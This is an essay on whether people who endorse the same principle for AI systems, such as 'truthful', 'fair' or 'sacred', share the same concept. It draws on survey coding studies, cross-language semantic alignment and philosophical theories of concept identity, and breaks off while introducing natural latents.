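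All three interpretations in the invented vote have counterparts in real answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 open-ended answers from PRISM, a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents were asked to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. A researcher coded each answer against a list of values. Truthfulness was the most common value, and 729 people (49 per cent) asked for it. No other value exceeded 23 per cent.

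Most of the 729 simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more wanted different things:

- Some wanted the AI to present all sides so that users could form their own opinions.
- Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group mentioned science or procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.
- Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to "political correctness" or "censorship".

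Many also asked the AI to admit uncertainty, which is compatible with all four. But the four can conflict with each other, since an expert consensus may be unpopular and some views have few supporters for good reason.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that people define truthfulness differently, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that the word covers several demands. The answers averaged 40 words and recorded what came to mind first. The researchers warn that leaving something out doesn't mean rejecting it, so someone who asked for sources may also want all sides presented. The analysis doesn't count how many people held each view, so it cannot replace the invented split of 50, 30 and 20. To establish false agreement, someone would have to show these people the same replies and see whether they chose differently.

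Even a choice between replies can be ambiguous. In one of 50 PRISM conversations the researchers examined, a user wanted to know whether COVID vaccines were safe, got accurate answers and regarded them as propaganda. That user may have had an unusual concept of truth, or an ordinary one and a different belief about vaccines.

The same paper cites the Global AI Dialogues, a 2025 study of laypeople's views in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. Participants broadly agreed that accessibility mattered, but when discussing AI in education, those in Nigeria took accessibility to mean the quality of the output, while those in Japan and Germany took it to mean personalisation. A rule that AI tutors must be "accessible" might therefore win support in all three countries but disappoint people in at least one. However, the participants may have shared a concept, such as being usable by everyone, and named whatever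 seemed most lacking where they lived. In that case, a clearer definition would not help, because the countries would need different improvements.

### Word meanings across languages

A developer who consults people in several languages also has to translate the ballot. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages from ten families. They relied on the principle that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. An algorithm read each language's Wikipedia and gave every word a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts received similar lists. For each meaning and pair of languages, the researchers then took three steps:

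1. They found the word's closest neighbours in the first language and recorded how close each one was.
2. They translated the word and its neighbours into the second language and recorded how close the translations were to one another.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of figures, repeated the procedure in the other direction, and averaged the results.

For example, the closest neighbours of the English "beautiful" are "colourful" (0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). The French equivalents have similarities of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20 to "beau". The correlation for these three neighbours alone is about 0.16, so the two words align poorly. A score of 1 would mean that the similarities rise and fall together perfectly. The average scores across languages vary widely:

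| Meaning | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, units of time and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Wind | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

Thompson and colleagues suggest that the best-aligned domains have a tight internal structure. A few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives, and once a culture counts in tens, the relation between five and ten is fixed. Verbs, conjunctions and prepositions aligned worst. *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages*, an earlier analysis of 55 languages by Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, also found substantial variation in words for politics, food, emotions and animals. Principles for AI use political and emotional words far more than words for numbers or family relationships.

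Emotion words have some structure in common across languages, however. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (2019) compared 2,474 languages using colexification, where a language has one word for two related ideas, as English uses "funny" for both amusing and strange. Language families differed significantly in which emotions they grouped under one word, and families that were geographically closer tended to group them more similarly. But all the families distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. A question about whether a reply feels pleasant may therefore be safer to translate than one that depends on an exact equivalent of "distress".

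Researchers disagree about whether the meanings of concrete words vary less across languages than those of abstract words. Thompson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a word's concreteness and how closely its meanings align across languages. But Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that concrete meanings vary less. They used Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. If they are right, abstract words such as "fairness" are especially risky to translate. Both studies compare whole languages, so neither measures how much two speakers of the same language differ.

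### Noise, typicality and passing attention

All these results could arise even if people have the same concepts. Participants may have answered carelessly, shared a category but disagreed only about which members are typical, or happened to think of different things that day.

Carelessness is the easiest explanation to test. If everyone shared one concept and answered with the same amount of random error, two people would agree as often as one person gives the same answer twice. The 2019 study paired each phrase with a reworded version that had the same meaning. The researchers excluded nine participants who were consistent on 70 per cent of the pairs or fewer, and two who had made the same guess about agreement every time. The remaining participants answered both versions the same way 86 per cent of the time. The later study repeated its questions exactly, and participants were consistent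 88 per cent of the time for similarities and 86 per cent for features.

Marti and colleagues contrast the 88 per cent with an average agreement between people of 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent depending on the word. These figures cannot be simple rates of agreement, because 33 per cent is too low. When 90 people choose between two options, agreement is lowest if they split evenly, and even then just over 49 per cent of pairs agree. The real gap between the two kinds of consistency is therefore probably smaller than the paper suggests.

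The clustering doesn't depend on that comparison. The researchers set the model's noise level so that two people in the same cluster would agree 88 per cent of the time, which is how often one person gives the same answer when a question is repeated. The model therefore allows for ordinary inconsistency when it assigns people to clusters.

It is harder to rule out that the differences reflect what people happened to be attending to at the time. Participants answered the repeated questions in the same session, so someone might compare animals by habitat throughout that session and by shape a week later. The second experiment found similar numbers of clusters with a different task, but it used different people and so couldn't show whether individuals keep their concepts over time. The objection applies more strongly to the PRISM analysis, which has only one short answer from each person.

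Typicality is a problem mainly for the similarity task. Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* discusses the 2023 study alongside the theory that concepts rest on prototypes, sets of features that determine how typical an example is. A blackbird, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Two people could agree about which animals are birds but differ about which are most typical, and the similarity task might put them in different clusters.

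Sorting borderline cases avoids part of this problem but creates another. People who all regard dusk as halfway between day and night still have to choose one, and slight leanings in opposite directions would make their shared concept look like two. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), a study of whether language models reproduce human conceptual diversity, similarly warns that population variability can be a flawed measure, partly because it assumes that people are certain of their own concepts. A forced choice still has some practical value, because a chatbot also has to answer or refuse. If people consistently lean in different directions, they will want different behaviour even if they would all call the case borderline.

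The comparison of languages needs different checks because it uses texts instead of participants. Its scores correlated at 0.33 with human ratings of how similar 201 Dutch and English word pairs were, and at 0.29 for 192 Japanese and English pairs. When the researchers averaged the Dutch and English results by domain, the correlation rose to 0.60, so the contrast between numbers and verbs is more trustworthy than the score for a single word such as "feather". When they compared two collections of English text, the average alignment was only 0.53. "Thirty" scored 0.98 and "rustle" scored 0, which suggests the method measures some words badly.

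Alignment was higher between similar cultures, which random error alone would not explain. The researchers measured cultural similarity with 92 non-linguistic traits, and the link remained after they controlled for language history and distance. But cultures may write about different subjects, which would change a word's neighbours without changing what the word applies to. Replications with film subtitles and general web text make it less likely that the results are peculiar to Wikipedia.

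### Coders have concepts too

Someone has to interpret open-ended answers before anyone can count them. For the PRISM analysis, a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two people's agreement had a kappa of 0.49. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

With a kappa of 0.49, two coders who each assigned a value to half the answers would agree on about 75 per cent of them. If each assigned it to a tenth, they would agree on about 91 per cent, mostly answers to which neither assigned it. The 0.49 is a weighted average over all the values, so agreement on truthfulness may have been better or worse. It also covers only agreement on whether an answer asked for truthfulness, not on which kind of truth the person wanted.

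A language model agreed slightly better with the human coding, with a kappa of 0.55 on the same sample and 0.51 on the full dataset. Higher agreement doesn't mean the model was more accurate, and the main coder had seen the model's results before finishing her own coding, which could have raised both figures. The second coder had not seen them.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute much of the disagreement among the human coders to stable but different interpretations of the codes, especially "Customisation" and one that combined helpfulness, friendship and love. For example, coders put some requests for a "helpful" AI under that combined code and others under "Utility". Voters likewise interpret the same principles in different ways.

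The codebook also affected the main result. It defined "Truthful" as relying on accurate, verifiable facts and "Honest" as being truthful in words and actions. 140 people asked for "Honest". If the PRISM researchers had merged the two categories, as Huang and colleagues did, the combined share would have been between 49 and 58 per cent, depending on how many people asked for both.

The researchers suggest that coders should develop the codebook together and discuss their decisions. That would probably raise kappa, but it could also teach coders to make the same mistakes about what respondents meant. To catch those mistakes, respondents would have to check the interpretation themselves or judge concrete cases, as they do in survey vignettes.

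Tests without coders still depend on words that researchers treat as shared. Participants who disagreed about "justice" may have pictured different events when they read the same sentence, and those who disagreed about whether Trump is "interesting" may have understood that word differently. The comparison of languages depends on a dictionary's translations of neighbouring words being correct. When people rate actual chatbot conversations, as in the DICES safety ratings, researchers don't have to describe the cases, but raters still have to interpret "safe". To detect a difference over one word with any of these methods, or with Chalmers's test, researchers must therefore assume that people understand the rest of the question alike.

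## What makes two people's concepts the same

In the invented vote on "truthful", people counted as sharing a concept if they would pick the same responses. Philosophers disagree about whether that is sufficient, or even necessary. The criterion matters to an aggregator (whoever pools the answers) because it determines which people count as agreeing. The main candidates are having the same extension, inferential role, or reference; having the same meaning under the best overall interpretation; taking part in a shared practice; and having similar rather than identical concepts.

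Esme and Farid both want an AI assistant to divide things fairly. Esme calls a division fair when the shares are equal, and Farid calls it fair when the shares are proportional to each person's contribution. If two flatmates win £300 in a poster competition and one of them did two-thirds of the work, Esme wants the assistant to suggest £150 each, and Farid wants it to suggest £200 for the one who did more and £100 for the other.

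Grace and Hugo both want an AI planning tool to keep new buildings off sacred ground, and both call the hill above their town sacred. Grace means that God has set the hill apart, while Hugo, who doesn't believe in God, means that the townspeople revere it.

### Same extension

By the simplest criterion, two people share a concept if they apply it to the same cases. An aggregator can observe how people sort cases, and an assistant's behaviour depends on how it sorts them. If Esme and Farid classified every division the same way, no suggested division could be fair by her concept but unfair by his.

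Two concepts can apply to exactly the same things and still be different. The standard example assumes that every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same creatures but express different ideas. The same problem arises with value words. If pleasure happened to be the only good, "good" and "pleasure" would apply to the same things, but someone who calls a thing good is recommending it, and someone who calls it a pleasure may not be.

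Defenders of the criterion can reply that it should cover possible cases as well as actual ones. An animal engineered to have a heart and an artificial blood filter instead of kidneys would fit the concept "animal with a heart" but not "animal with kidneys". Some pairs of concepts would still apply to exactly the same cases. For example, every possible triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles. But an assistant would sort triangles the same way under either description.

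In practice, agreement on past cases may not extend to new ones, as with Ana's and Ben's concepts of harm. Esme and Farid agree about every division among people who did the same amount of work, so a record of such divisions would show no difference between them. Grace and Hugo agree that the hill is sacred today, but if everyone who reveres it moved away, only Grace would still call it sacred. If historians showed that the miracle behind the shrine was a hoax, Grace might decide that the hill had never been sacred, while Hugo would still call it sacred as long as people revered it.

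A random sample can limit the risk for familiar cases. If two people disagree on a fraction $d$ of cases, the chance that they agree on all $n$ cases drawn at random is $(1-d)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $d$ is about $3/n$. After 100 agreements, an aggregator can therefore be fairly confident that the two disagree on less than 3 per cent of similar cases. But if 1 division in 100 involves unequal work, Esme and Farid have a 37 per cent chance of agreeing on all 100, even though they disagree about every such division. To apply the criterion well, an aggregator needs cases designed to separate the likely rival concepts as well as a random sample.

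### Same inferential role

A concept's inferential role is the part it plays in reasoning, including what leads a person to apply it and what they conclude when they do. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, trace the appeal of this criterion to an argument from Gottlob Frege. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but someone can deny that they are the same thing without contradicting themselves. If the two expressions therefore differ in meaning, the difference may lie in what people infer from them.

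The word "fair" plays partly the same role in Esme's and Farid's reasoning. If either of them thinks a split was unfair, they conclude that somebody has a legitimate complaint. But Esme judges a split by comparing the shares with one another, while Farid compares each share with the work behind it. Grace and Hugo both infer from the hill's sacredness that nobody should build on it, but only Hugo would infer that the hill would stop being sacred if people stopped revering it. A survey could detect this difference while people still revere the hill, so people's inferences can reveal more about how they would judge new cases than their past verdicts do.

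Fodor and Lepore object that once some inferences count towards meaning, it is hard to say why the rest shouldn't. If they all count, the result is meaning holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) formulates this as the view that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the others. Inferences connect "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", so a new belief about Australia would change what a person means by "squirrel". Two people would share a concept only if they shared every belief. If they had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 1,000 independent beliefs, their chance of agreeing on all of them would be about 4 in 100,000.

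If holism were true, an aggregator could not separate differences in concepts from differences in beliefs. If Ana and Ben disagreed about what fasting does to the body, they would also have different concepts of harm, and almost every popular principle would produce false agreement. Strictly speaking, people could not disagree, because two people who gave opposite answers to a question would have understood it differently.

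The usual way to avoid this is to count only some inferences as part of a concept, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". That requires distinguishing analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, from synthetic truths, which hold because of the facts. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that belief in a fundamental division between the two is ill-founded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have since become more optimistic about drawing the distinction, but that it remains controversial.

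Fodor and Lepore's second objection is that the meaning of "brown cow" depends only on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and how the phrase combines them, but what people infer from it also depends on what they believe about brown cows. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, ten of the cows are brown, and the only dangerous things are nine of those ten brown cows. A cow then has a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous, as does a brown thing, but a brown cow has a 90 per cent chance. Similarly, a developer who knew what voters infer from "fair" and from "wage" might still not know what they infer from "fair wage".

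Holists can reply by building more into each word's role. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, although neither "pet" nor "fish" seems to imply it. A holist can say that the role of "pet" already includes "weighs less than three ounces if it is a fish". This preserves the principle that meanings combine, but it makes each word's role enormous, so two people are even less likely to share one.

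*Holism* (Block, 1998) lists three responses to the instability of meaning. Holists can replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, adopt a theory that divides meaning into two factors, or accept that changing a belief and changing a meaning are the same thing. Eric Lormand also suggests that each symbol has several meanings, so people could share some of them. Margolis and Laurence reply that the additional meanings would be unstable for much the same reason as single ones.

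An aggregator doesn't need a general theory of what makes concepts the same. For a rule about dividing money, it could ask people whether greater effort, greater need or an earlier promise justifies a larger share, and count them as sharing a concept of fairness if their answers match. Values cards, which are short written records of what a person attends to when choosing by a given value, provide this kind of evidence. Choosing the questions still requires judging which inferences matter, and someone could object if they weren't asked about effort.

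### Same reference

People with very different beliefs can still talk about the same thing. A child and a chemist both refer to water, although the child knows nothing about molecules. If sharing a concept means referring to the same thing, they share the concept of water. The world or a community of experts can determine what a word refers to.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth is the best-known argument that people's concepts depend partly on the world around them. *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (Dowell, 2014) discusses a version in which a distant planet resembles Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. Putnam thought they would change their minds on discovering XYZ, because people on Earth use "water" for whatever is the same liquid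 as the samples around them. Two speakers could therefore describe and use their "water" in the same way but have different concepts.

Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the concept a person uses can depend on how experts use the word. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts the correction. If he had been using a private concept that covered thighs, his belief would not have needed correcting. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for pains like his in the thigh. His belief would be true there, because it would be about a different condition.

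To apply this criterion, an aggregator needs to know whose corrections people would accept and what those experts would say. The criterion works well for "toxic" or "contagious". Voters who want an assistant to warn them about toxic substances don't need to agree on a list if they would all let toxicologists write it.

"Sacred" is a harder case, because Grace might accept a correction from her church, whereas Hugo would ask the townspeople. What Grace's word refers to may also depend on whether God exists, which a developer cannot realistically settle before counting votes. If God set the hill apart, her word refers to something that Hugo's does not. If there is no God, her word may refer to nothing, or to the reverence that Hugo has in mind, although she would deny it.

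Esme and Farid have no experts on fairness whom they both accept, so experts cannot fix what "fair" refers to for them, but the world might. Some moral realists hold that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causes people to use it, much as "water" refers to H₂O. Horgan and Timmons devised Moral Twin Earth in the early 1990s to argue against this view. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, they defend the argument against a critic who thinks the intuitions behind it are unreliable.

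Moral Twin Earth resembles Earth, and its inhabitants also use "good" and "right" to judge conduct and decide how to act. But a different natural property governs their use of the words. For instance, Earth's moral thinking might be mainly about consequences and theirs mainly about duties. If "right" worked like "water", visitors from Earth should conclude that the inhabitants are talking about something else. Horgan and Timmons find it more natural to say that the two peoples disagree about what is right. Esme and Farid likewise seem to disagree about what is fair, even though they call divisions fair because of different features.

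Philosophers dispute how much this intuition proves. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the story leaves out too much and loses its force when someone fills in the details. Others accept that the two peoples only appear to disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* rejects. Dowell questions the method itself, arguing that theories of meaning are empirical and that speaking English well gives nobody special knowledge of an imaginary language. Intuitions about that language would be evidence only if competent speakers implicitly knew what determines a word's reference in every possible environment, and Dowell thinks this asks too much of anyone learning a language.

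Realists can also draw on Plunkett and Sundell's point that people can really disagree without sharing meanings. Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, develop this point for disputes that are not about how to use a word. In their example, Kano, a visitor from another world, horrifies Sonya by seeming to say that torturing conscious beings for fun is acceptable. If his word "torture" means "play with", the dispute is merely verbal. But if he does mean torture, and his word "conscious" means "able to speak", they still disagree despite partly misunderstanding each other, because he accepts torturing conscious beings that can speak and she doesn't. Elliott and Isserow support this verdict with their own intuitions and an informal poll of colleagues.

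They make a similar argument about Moral Twin Earth. Sonya says that giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano says that it isn't. Both may be speaking truly if "obligatory" means something different on each world. But Sonya also believes that people usually ought, all things considered, to give to charity unless they have strong reasons of self-interest not to, and Kano denies that. Sonya and Kano can disagree about this without sharing any specifically moral concept.

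An aggregator can use the same approach. If Esme says that the assistant should suggest £150 each and Farid says £200 and £100, their wishes conflict whether or not they mean the same thing by "fair". The method still depends on a shared understanding of "should", which Chalmers's test may be unable to check.

### Best overall interpretation

An interpreter can ask which meanings make the best sense of everything a person says and does. Two people then share a concept if the best interpretation of each gives their words the same meaning. This approach is attractive because it uses verdicts, inferences and surroundings together, so a single odd answer isn't enough to show that someone has a different concept.

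Quine's best-known challenge to the idea of sameness of meaning, published in 1960, concerns a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as", and each of the three meanings would fit the answers under some translation of that phrase. Quine concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation.

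Much of this indeterminacy would not affect aggregation. A planning tool that protects rabbits would refuse the same building permits as one that protects undetached rabbit parts. The indeterminacy matters when rival interpretations of a person's words would lead an AI to behave differently. For example, interpreting "fair" as equality or as desert leads to different decisions when some people have worked more than others.

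What someone says depends on both what they mean and what they believe, and an interpreter knows neither at the start. Donald Davidson proposed narrowing the options with a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards, and chooses meanings accordingly. He argued that this is unavoidable, because an interpreter who finds almost everything a speaker says false has no good reason to think they have understood the speaker.

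Charitable interpretation can make a real disagreement look merely verbal. Suppose Esme is working out what Farid means by "fair". If he means "equal", he is wrong whenever he defends unequal shares, but if he means "in proportion to contribution", he is nearly always right. Charity favors the second reading, which makes their disagreement verbal, although Farid may insist that Esme is mistaken about fairness. Similarly, an interpreter who doesn't believe in God could make most of Grace's statements about sacred places true by taking "sacred" to mean "revered", but Grace would object that she was talking about God.

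A common amendment to the principle of charity is that the interpreter should attribute understandable beliefs instead of true ones. Grace grew up in a church, so her belief that God set the hill apart is easy to explain, even for someone who thinks it false. The amendment keeps her concept distinct from Hugo's, but the interpreter now has to know how she came by her beliefs. For the PRISM user who considered accurate replies about vaccines to be propaganda, strict charity would favour attributing an unusual concept of truth, while the amended principle allows the interpreter to attribute a mistaken belief. If a developer has an AI model interpret people's answers, the model's beliefs can become the standard for what is true or understandable.

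In the 1980s David Lewis added a constraint from the world, arguing that interpretations should favour natural properties. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them really resemble each other. Someone who has always used "green" correctly could in principle mean "green until 2050 and blue afterwards", since that fits every past use. Lewis's constraint favours plain "green" because it is the more natural property.

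*Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (Dunaway, 2016) applies this idea to moral words. If one property is natural enough that "right" refers to it on both Earth and Moral Twin Earth, the inhabitants of the two planets are talking about the same thing even though they use the word differently. That would explain why they seem to disagree.

The constraint's implications for "fair" are less clear. Suppose Farid has judged 100 divisions, and equality fits 80 of his verdicts while desert fits 98. To conclude that he means equality, an interpreter would have to consider it natural enough, compared with desert, to outweigh 18 additional errors. There is no agreed scale for weighing naturalness against errors, and equality and desert are both simple ideas. The theorem about natural latents is a more recent attempt to specify mathematically which categories different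 observers can translate. Natural latents are quantities that an observer can recover from each of several parts of the evidence.

The evidence needed is correspondingly broad. An aggregator would need many of a person's judgements, their reasons, and some idea of what they know.

### Participation in a shared practice

Laura and François Schroeter argue that people can share a concept of a topic even when their ideas about it differ. *A New Interpretivist Metasemantics for Fundamental Legal Disagreements* (Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, 2020) gives the example of a conversation about Ruth Crawford Seeger. One person calls her the most important American composer of the twentieth century, another denies it, and a third asks who she is. The third person knows almost nothing about her, but all three are talking about the same woman because their remarks belong to one conversation.

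They extend the point to a dispute between two lawyers. A newspaper reports that a businessman has helped the police investigate the mafia, and he sues for defamation. The newspaper's lawyer argues that a report is defamatory only if it lowers someone's reputation among right-thinking people. The businessman's lawyer replies that a reputation as an informer could ruin him in his own circle. The lawyers have different theories of defamation, and perhaps of law itself, but they are clearly arguing about the same topic. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had made a similar point about liberty and equality. He thought people share these concepts by sharing practices, not by agreeing on how to identify examples.

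Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, propose three conditions for two uses of a word to express the same concept in the strict sense:

1. A continuous chain of memory and communication connects them, along which people automatically take each use to be about the same topic as the last.
2. The ways people understand the word don't diverge so radically that no single interpretation could fit both uses.
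3. The purposes of the practice call for the word to refer to one thing throughout.

To find out what that one thing is, participants first ask what purposes have sustained and justified the practice, and then what would best serve those purposes. Some philosophers think the main purpose of talking about "free will" is to explain what causes actions, and others think it is to decide when to praise and blame. Each view leads to a different account of which actions are free. Schroeter and Schroeter expect participants to argue about both steps and offer no algorithm for settling them.

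On this account, Esme and Farid almost certainly share the concept of fairness. They learned the word in the same community, each considers the other's objections relevant, and both want an account of fairness they could defend to the other. Either or both may be wrong about it. This explains their argument better than saying each has a private concept. But it also means that people can share a concept and still want opposite behaviour from an assistant. If an aggregator counted their votes for "Be fair" as agreement because they share the concept, the result would show only that they agree on the topic.

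Gradual drift is the hard case for the account. In a story that Schroeter and Schroeter take from Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. The two uses refer to different places, even though a continuous chain of speakers connects them. Schroeter and Schroeter reply that when incompatible interpretations of a tradition are equally good, interpreters should divide the tradition so that each part has its own referent.

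"Sacred" may need such a division. Hugo's use of the word descends from believers' use, so the chain is intact. If the purpose of calling places sacred is to keep track of what God has claimed, Hugo has moved the word to something else, as Marco Polo did. If the purpose is to mark what people must not violate, he and Grace still share one concept and disagree about what makes a place inviolable. An aggregator would need the word's history and evidence of how its users respond to one another, such as whether Grace treats Hugo's claims about the hill as mistakes or as a change of subject.

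Asking Grace and Hugo whether they mean the same thing would not be enough. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that people can be wrong about this even when comparing their own thoughts. They imagine a man called Peter who once saw the singer Pavarotti floating in a lake. Someone later moves Peter to Twin Earth without his knowledge. Years afterwards, he sees Pavarotti's double floating in a pool and concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. On their account, Peter has confused two concepts and cannot discover this by reflection, because he doesn't know he has moved.

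The usual explanation of Burge's arthritis case is that the patient defers to experts, so the patient's own standard for "arthritis" is whatever they mean by it. *Semantic Deference versus Semantic Coordination* (Schroeter and Schroeter, 2016) instead explains such cases by the causal and historical connections between speakers. An aggregator might not notice the difference for "arthritis", but it matters more for "fair", because people can coordinate on a topic even if none of them regards anyone else as an authority.

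The account describes how people should correct their thinking, not how they actually think, and Schroeter and Schroeter accept that other ways of identifying concepts may serve other purposes better. If we want to predict how Farid will divide a prize, for example, his actual habits matter more than the standard he and Esme are trying to find.

### Similarity in place of identity

If hardly any two people have exactly the same concept, an aggregator might measure how similar their concepts are rather than require them to be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the appeal to similarity as a popular reply to the problems of holism. A husband and wife don't mean exactly the same thing by "cat", but they can communicate because they share most of their beliefs about cats.

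Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, which he set out in a book in 2000, gives similarity a geometrical form. Each case is a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colours. A natural concept is a convex region of the space, which means that if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. The distance between two points $a$ and $b$ and their similarity are commonly calculated as

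$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(a_i-b_i)^2},\qquad s(a,b)=e^{-c\,d(a,b)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the positions of the two points on dimension $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that dimension, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

An aggregator could compare two people's concepts by measuring the distance between their typical examples. Suppose fairness has two dimensions, equality of shares and match with contribution, each running from 0 to 1. Esme's typical fair division is at (1, 0.5) and Farid's is at (0.5, 1). With both weights and $c$ set to 1, the distance is 0.71 and the similarity is 0.49.

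The objection is that these numbers presuppose a common set of dimensions. If Esme gives contribution no weight, the distance by her measure is 0.5 and the similarity rises to 0.61. The problem is worse for "sacred", because Grace classifies places partly by their relation to God, and Hugo's space may have no such dimension. Leaving out that dimension makes their concepts look almost identical, while including it puts them far apart. To choose the dimensions, an aggregator must first decide which of Grace's and Hugo's ideas correspond, but similarity was meant to replace that question.

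A possible reply is to compare the pattern of distances between cases instead of the dimensions. If Grace and Hugo both judged the hill to be more like a cemetery than a football ground, and agreed on many other such comparisons, their concepts would have a similar structure whatever dimensions they used. Thompson and colleagues compared languages in much this way, but they needed a dictionary, and an aggregator similarly needs a set of cases that everyone identifies in the same way. Two people whose concepts have a similar structure can also reach different verdicts, because they can draw the boundary of "sacred" in different places.

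Similarity also doesn't sort people into clear groups. Suppose Ines's typical fair division is at (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, her similarity to each of Esme and Farid is 0.70. If an aggregator treats concepts as the same when their similarity is above 0.6, Ines shares a concept with each of them, but Esme and Farid don't share one with each other. Any grouping depends on a cut-off and on a rule for people like Ines who fall between groups. To apply the criterion, an aggregator needs many similarity judgements about common cases, a defensible choice of dimensions or anchors, and a reason for the cut-off.

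### Familiar cases and new ones

Same extension is usually the best criterion for questions similar to those people have already judged, because it is easy to test and measures what the assistant will do. Grace and Hugo can count as agreeing on a rule that protects the hill while it has worshippers, because no permit decision under that rule would please one and offend the other. Similarity is a reasonable substitute if small differences between concepts change few responses. For technical words, shared reference saves voters effort, because they can leave the boundaries to experts they accept.

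Applying a concept to new cases requires more than past verdicts. Suppose that three colleagues share a £300 bonus and that one of them had an AI model do most of her part. Equal shares would still be £100 each. Farid's answer depends on whether he rewards effort or results, and his past verdicts may not show which, because people who worked harder usually achieved more. An aggregator could test the inferential role of his concept by asking him whether someone who works quickly deserves less than someone who takes twice as long to produce the same thing. Gärdenfors's convex regions help with cases that lie between familiar ones, but this case may not lie between them.

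If Farid has no answer ready, someone has to interpret his concept more broadly or ask what rewarding contributions is for. These methods can lead to different conclusions about whose concept the assistant should extend. Interpreting people one at a time could produce different answers for Esme and Farid, which an aggregation rule would then have to weigh. Under the shared-practice criterion, the interpreter instead looks for a single answer that Esme and Farid could each justify to the other, and may find that Farid has been wrong about fairness all along.

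A developer who adopts the shared-practice criterion therefore settles part of the dispute before counting anyone's preferences. This is easier to defend for "fair" than for "sacred", because Esme and Farid both accept that they could be mistaken and recognise many of the same considerations. Grace and Hugo don't agree on what would count as a mistake about the sacred, so applying one shared concept to new places would probably impose one person's concept on the other.

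## When one person's concepts can be translated into another's

Grace and Hugo may never agree on what makes a place sacred, but a planning tool could still serve both of them if it can translate between their concepts. One person's concept translates into another's terms if the second person's full description of a situation is enough to work out whether the first person's concept applies. This is a weaker requirement than sharing the concept. For example, someone who thinks in degrees Celsius can work out whether a friend would call the day "freezing" without using that category themselves.

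In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a condition under which one person's concepts must be translatable into another's. They start from a problem they credit to Quine, that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. They ask how one reasoner, Alice, can guarantee that her concepts will translate into the terms of another, Bob, whatever his terms are.

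### Two transcripts and one policy

Alice and Bob are idealised Bayesian reasoners, meaning they assign a probability to every possibility and revise those probabilities consistently as evidence comes in. Both model two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are parts of the world that people can check. Each also uses a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes but that helps explain what people observe. Alice's latent is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Each latent can be one concept or several.

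Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the evidence into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they must make the same predictions about it. If $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models, then for every possible observation $x$,

$$P[X=x\mid M^A]=P[X=x\mid M^B]$$

They can disagree about everything else.

For example, suppose they are reading two transcripts from an AI assistant. The developer has set the assistant either to say what reliable sources support or to present all sides, and each transcript makes the policy obvious. The bit $W$ represents the policy, and the bits $a$ and $b$ represent the languages of the first and second transcripts, each English or French, so $X_1=(W,a)$ and $X_2=(W,b)$. All three bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

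A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent of each other once its value is fixed:

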